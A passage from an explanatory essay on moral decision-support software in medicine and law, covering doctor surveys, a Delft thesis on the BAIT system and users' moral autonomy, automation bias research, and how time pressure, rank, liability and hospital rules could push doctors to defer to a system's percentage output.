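| More objectivity, less bias | 88 | Over-reliance, especially by inexperienced doctors | 55 |
| Better procedures | 50 | Wrong predictions | 46 |

About one doctor in seven mentioned over-reliance, but the share who feared it may be higher because the researchers didn't ask about it directly. One doctor expected colleagues to treat the program as responsible and stop thinking for themselves.

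The researchers recruited from an online panel of doctors, paid each participant €10 and stopped when both groups were full. They report no response rate and suspect their participants were more comfortable with technology than most doctors.

None of these answers shows what a doctor would do with a prediction on the screen. Approval and use can differ even for human ethics services. Most of the doctors considered these services useful in difficult situations, but of the 82% whose hospital offered one, only 59% had ever used it, and some of the rest may never have needed to.

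Doctors who found ethically difficult situations stressful viewed the program slightly more favourably, with a correlation of 0.10. This could be weak evidence that people use advice to escape a painful choice. Stress had the same correlation with finding human ethics services useful, so stressed doctors may have wanted help from any source.

In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants accepted language models as support if doctors used them critically. One thought that AI has no morals or ethics, and that these stay "completely with us". That is a reasonable view of responsibility, but a doctor can defer to a system and still be fully responsible for the decision, as Smit is for her recommendation even though she switched to surgery because of the 80%.

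### Eleven experts on BAIT

Yildiz (2021), in *The Human in Command*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studied whether BAIT's users felt that it respected their moral autonomy. Yildiz defines a morally autonomous person as one who has both the responsibility and the authority to supervise the situation and the system morally. Four conditions, taken from work by Van den Hoven, threaten this autonomy:

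- The user cannot inspect how the system works or trace its advice.
- The user has to make a particular kind of decision in limited time, without help from colleagues.
- The system may contain errors or behave unpredictably.
- The user can no longer question the system critically, partly because of the other three conditions.

A hospital could check for most of these conditions without knowing which decisions were right. For example, it could find out whether a doctor on a night shift can see which facts produced the 80% and can reach a colleague.

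Yildiz wrote 24 statements about how well BAIT met certain conditions, such as that users can still take responsibility for their choices, and six about how important those conditions were. Of the 45 people approached, 11 replied. They came from the Groningen hospital that ran the newborn pilot, an Amsterdam hospital that had modelled intensive-care admissions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the consulting firm Deloitte, which had modelled decisions about public tenders. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 3.85 for how well BAIT met the conditions and about 4.4 for how important the conditions were.

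| Aspect | How well BAIT supports it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Access to relevant information | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Tracing how the advice came about | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Consulting colleagues | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Developing and recognising expertise | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Questioning the advice critically | 3.9 | 4.3 |

The largest gap concerned colleagues. The statement about expertise scored lowest because most respondents thought BAIT would make it harder to recognise new experts in their department. In interviews before the survey, Deloitte staff worried that people who regularly used such a model would not develop a feel for their industry.

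These scores can't show whether BAIT preserves its users' autonomy, because no organisation was yet using it to make decisions. Yildiz invited people who had taken part in the choice experiments, so the respondents were rating a model built from their own group's choices. When they agreed that they could still consider their choices critically, they were predicting their own behaviour, and someone who deferred without noticing would also agree.

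Eleven people are too few to validate the questionnaire, as Yildiz acknowledges. The gap between the two columns may also come partly from the wording, because each importance score rests on a single statement that few professionals would reject, for example that being able to consult colleagues is important. The questionnaire did not cover system errors or the time available for a decision, although a doctor may be most likely to defer wrongly when she is in a hurry and the system has made a mistake. Caspar Chorus, who co-founded the company that sells BAIT, was one of the thesis supervisors.

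The thesis is still useful as a list of what to measure once people use the system. Its results also suggest a risk that doctors will consult the percentage instead of each other.

### When professionals get advice and then decide

It is hard to find experiments, even from 2025 and 2026, in which doctors, ethics consultants, lawyers or social workers receive moral advice from a system and then make a decision. Mugu and colleagues and Mitsuyama and colleagues tested language models' answers to medical cases, but not how doctors used those answers.

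*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* comes closer. In its pilot study, people with knowledge and experience of ethical decision-making compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 20 dilemmas from his *New York Times* column. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that differences in style would matter less. But participants only judged which advice was more useful and made no decisions of their own.

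The indirect evidence comes from factual judgements. The general practitioners mentioned in *Stuck on Suggestions*, for example, moved their estimates of cancer risk on average just over halfway towards an AI's. This shows that an AI can influence doctors considerably despite their medical training, but not that they moved as far when the AI was wrong.

*Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?* (Delacroix, 2018) describes an experiment by Skitka and colleagues that tested automation bias more directly. Participants did a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended decisions. When the computer missed an important event, for example, those working without it did better. Delacroix points out that a pilot's options and the relevant information are well defined, whereas in many legal matters even describing the problem involves a value judgement.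 The newborn dilemma is closer to the legal cases.

Later tests can reveal a wrong diagnosis, so a hospital can count how often its doctors accepted one from an AI. No such test exists for the choice between surgery and comfort care. Doctors who deferred too readily on that choice would get little feedback, so the habit could last longer than it would in diagnosis. Doctors might instead be more cautious from the start because they know that nobody can check the advice.

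Researchers could still test for automation bias in moral advice by planting a factual error. One group of doctors would read a file containing a poor brain scan, next to an output of 80% calculated from a good scan. They should notice the mismatch whatever they think about surgery. A second group would judge the same file without the output. If more doctors in the first group recommended surgery, and few of them mentioned the scan, the output would have led them to overlook evidence in the file.

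Professionals take part in such experiments. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 intensive-care physicians each spent about an hour in a physical simulation. About half of them had less than five years' experience. A study of moral advice would need more doctors, or several decisions from each. If 19 junior and 19 senior doctors made one decision each, and about half of each group followed the advice, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 32 percentage points.

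### Arguments that depend on missing evidence

Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, reviewed 44 papers that gave reasons for or against moral decision-support systems. Only one was based on empirical research, and 20 were commentaries. Most discussed either METHAD or a proposed program for predicting patients' wishes. Of the five tools in the review, only METHAD had been built.

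Supporters in these papers expect programs to predict patients' wishes more accurately than relatives do and to relieve relatives and staff of some of the burden of deciding. A program could also help small hospitals that have no ethics service, and some supporters think it would improve users' ethical skills.

Critics object that a program may reduce deliberation to statistical correlations. They also fear that it would add to a relative's stress by contradicting her, and that staff who no longer work through hard cases would not develop ethical sensitivity. They worry, too, that hospitals or insurers could adjust a program to suit their budgets.

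The two sides disagree partly about values, but they also make opposite predictions about whether relatives will feel more or less stress on average and whether trainees' judgement will improve or decline. A hospital could test the prediction about judgement by training some doctors with the program and others without it, then asking both groups to explain their decisions on new cases unaided.

Such a test would need an agreed way to judge the explanations. Benzinger and colleagues point out that researchers still dispute how to measure the quality of ordinary ethics consultations, which makes it hard to tell whether a program improves on them. They also found almost no discussion of how people interact with these systems, although that is a central topic in research on other medical software.

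### Time, rank and blame

No direct experiments have tested the effects of working conditions, so we can only make informed guesses. Time pressure probably increases deference, because checking advice takes time. The German doctors most often hoped for faster decisions, and one mentioned borderline situations that leave no time to consult colleagues or an ethics service. Doctors would then most want to use the program when they were least able to check its output. But a doctor in a hurry might not use it at all if it needed 14 facts before giving an answer.

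Seniority could help or hurt a doctor's use of the system's advice. A junior doctor may have better reason to defer, because the experts are more likely to know something she doesn't. But she also has more to lose from deferring every time, since she still has to learn to make these decisions herself. A senior doctor may be better at spotting bad advice but also quicker to dismiss good advice. In the German survey, older doctors had a slightly stronger preference for human ethics services over the program (a correlation of 0.10). Yildiz recommends designing the system to account for differences in expertise.

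The German doctors rarely mentioned responsibility or liability in their answers. Yet liability could strongly affect how much doctors defer, depending on how courts treated the system's output. If a court took an output of 80% as evidence of what careful doctors would do, a doctor who chose comfort care would be taking a legal risk, which would add to the pressure to comply that Vierhout describes. If the court instead required doctors to use their own judgement, they could not defend themselves by citing the system and would have a reason to examine its advice.

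The effect of having to justify a decision to colleagues or parents also depends on what they ask. A doctor whose department asks only whether she followed the system's output can satisfy it by doing so. If her colleagues ask for her reasons, she will have to think about the girl's case before the meeting.

Delacroix reports three explanations that Skitka and colleagues proposed for automation bias. People avoid mental effort, they work less hard when they share a task with a computer, as they might with a human teammate, and they may treat the computer as an authority. Employers can encourage people to treat a system as an authority by saying it was introduced to reduce human error, which implies that it is more reliable than the staff. Delacroix adds that responsibility for a value judgement can be hard to bear, which makes it tempting to "pass the moral buck" to a machine.

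Heyen and Salloch (2021), in *The ethics of machine learning-based clinical decision support*, argue that doctors can't do their work by applying rules mechanically. A doctor has to fit general knowledge to a particular patient and help without taking over the patient's decisions. They warn that hospitals may direct or pay doctors to use a system for reasons other than the patient's concern, such as using patient data to develop it further. They find the guidelines on such conflicts of interest less clear than those for clinical trials.

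Visser's hospital requires doctors to follow the output, but a weaker rule could also encourage them to do so. A hospital could let its doctors decide freely but require a written explanation whenever they depart from the output. A doctor working at three in the morning would then have an incentive to follow it, because that would take one click, while disagreeing might take twenty minutes. Requiring the same explanation in both cases would remove that incentive but add paperwork.

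Yildiz suggests using percentage thresholds to pick out cases that doctors should discuss with colleagues. If the hospital chose outputs between 30% and 70%, doctors would discuss the cases that divide the experts. But a wrongly entered brain scan could push an output to 80%, and doctors would then not have the discussion in which someone might have noticed the mistake.

### Helping lawyers meet their own responsibility

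Delacroix thinks the case for automating legal work often rests on too narrow a view of what professionals owe their clients. She is responding to Richard and Daniel Susskind's *The Future of the Professions*, which argues that people mainly need a reliable outcome and do not necessarily need the professional to be altruistic. If the Susskinds are right, a sufficiently reliable system could replace the professional, and nothing would be lost by deferring to it.

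Delacroix replies that clients are vulnerable in a way that a reliable outcome alone doesn't address. Someone accused of murder, or going through a divorce, may lose the sense of having any say in who they are. A lawyer can make this worse by treating the client as a case to process. A mountain guide's client may be in greater physical danger, but isn't vulnerable in this way. Delacroix argues that how lawyers treat such clients affects society's commitment to people's equal moral worth, so lawyers should use systems that help them meet this responsibility themselves.

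She thinks professionals' ethical lapses mostly come from failing to notice considerations only distantly connected to the client's question. In a company merger, for example, a lawyer may overlook the effects on the local community. Under her proposal, a good system could point out those effects and leave the lawyer to decide what to do about them. To test such a system, researchers would have to check whether lawyers noticed more of what mattered, including in later cases without the system's help, rather than count how often they followed its recommendations.

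Delacroix accepts some automation. She sees little harm in automating challenges to parking fines, and she would welcome an app that tells dismissed workers about their right to severance pay, as long as it also directs them to human advice. That condition is hard to meet where few lawyers are available or affordable. For a worker who can't get a lawyer, an imperfect app may be much better than nothing.

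Delacroix favours giving professionals systems that keep learning from their corrections. She fears that people who trust a machine to do their moral thinking will get out of practice, and that their shared values will then stop developing. Making regular corrections would keep lawyers involved, but only if they had time to think about the corrections. A lawyer with forty files might approve whatever the system proposed, and it would then learn from her approval as if she had considered each case.
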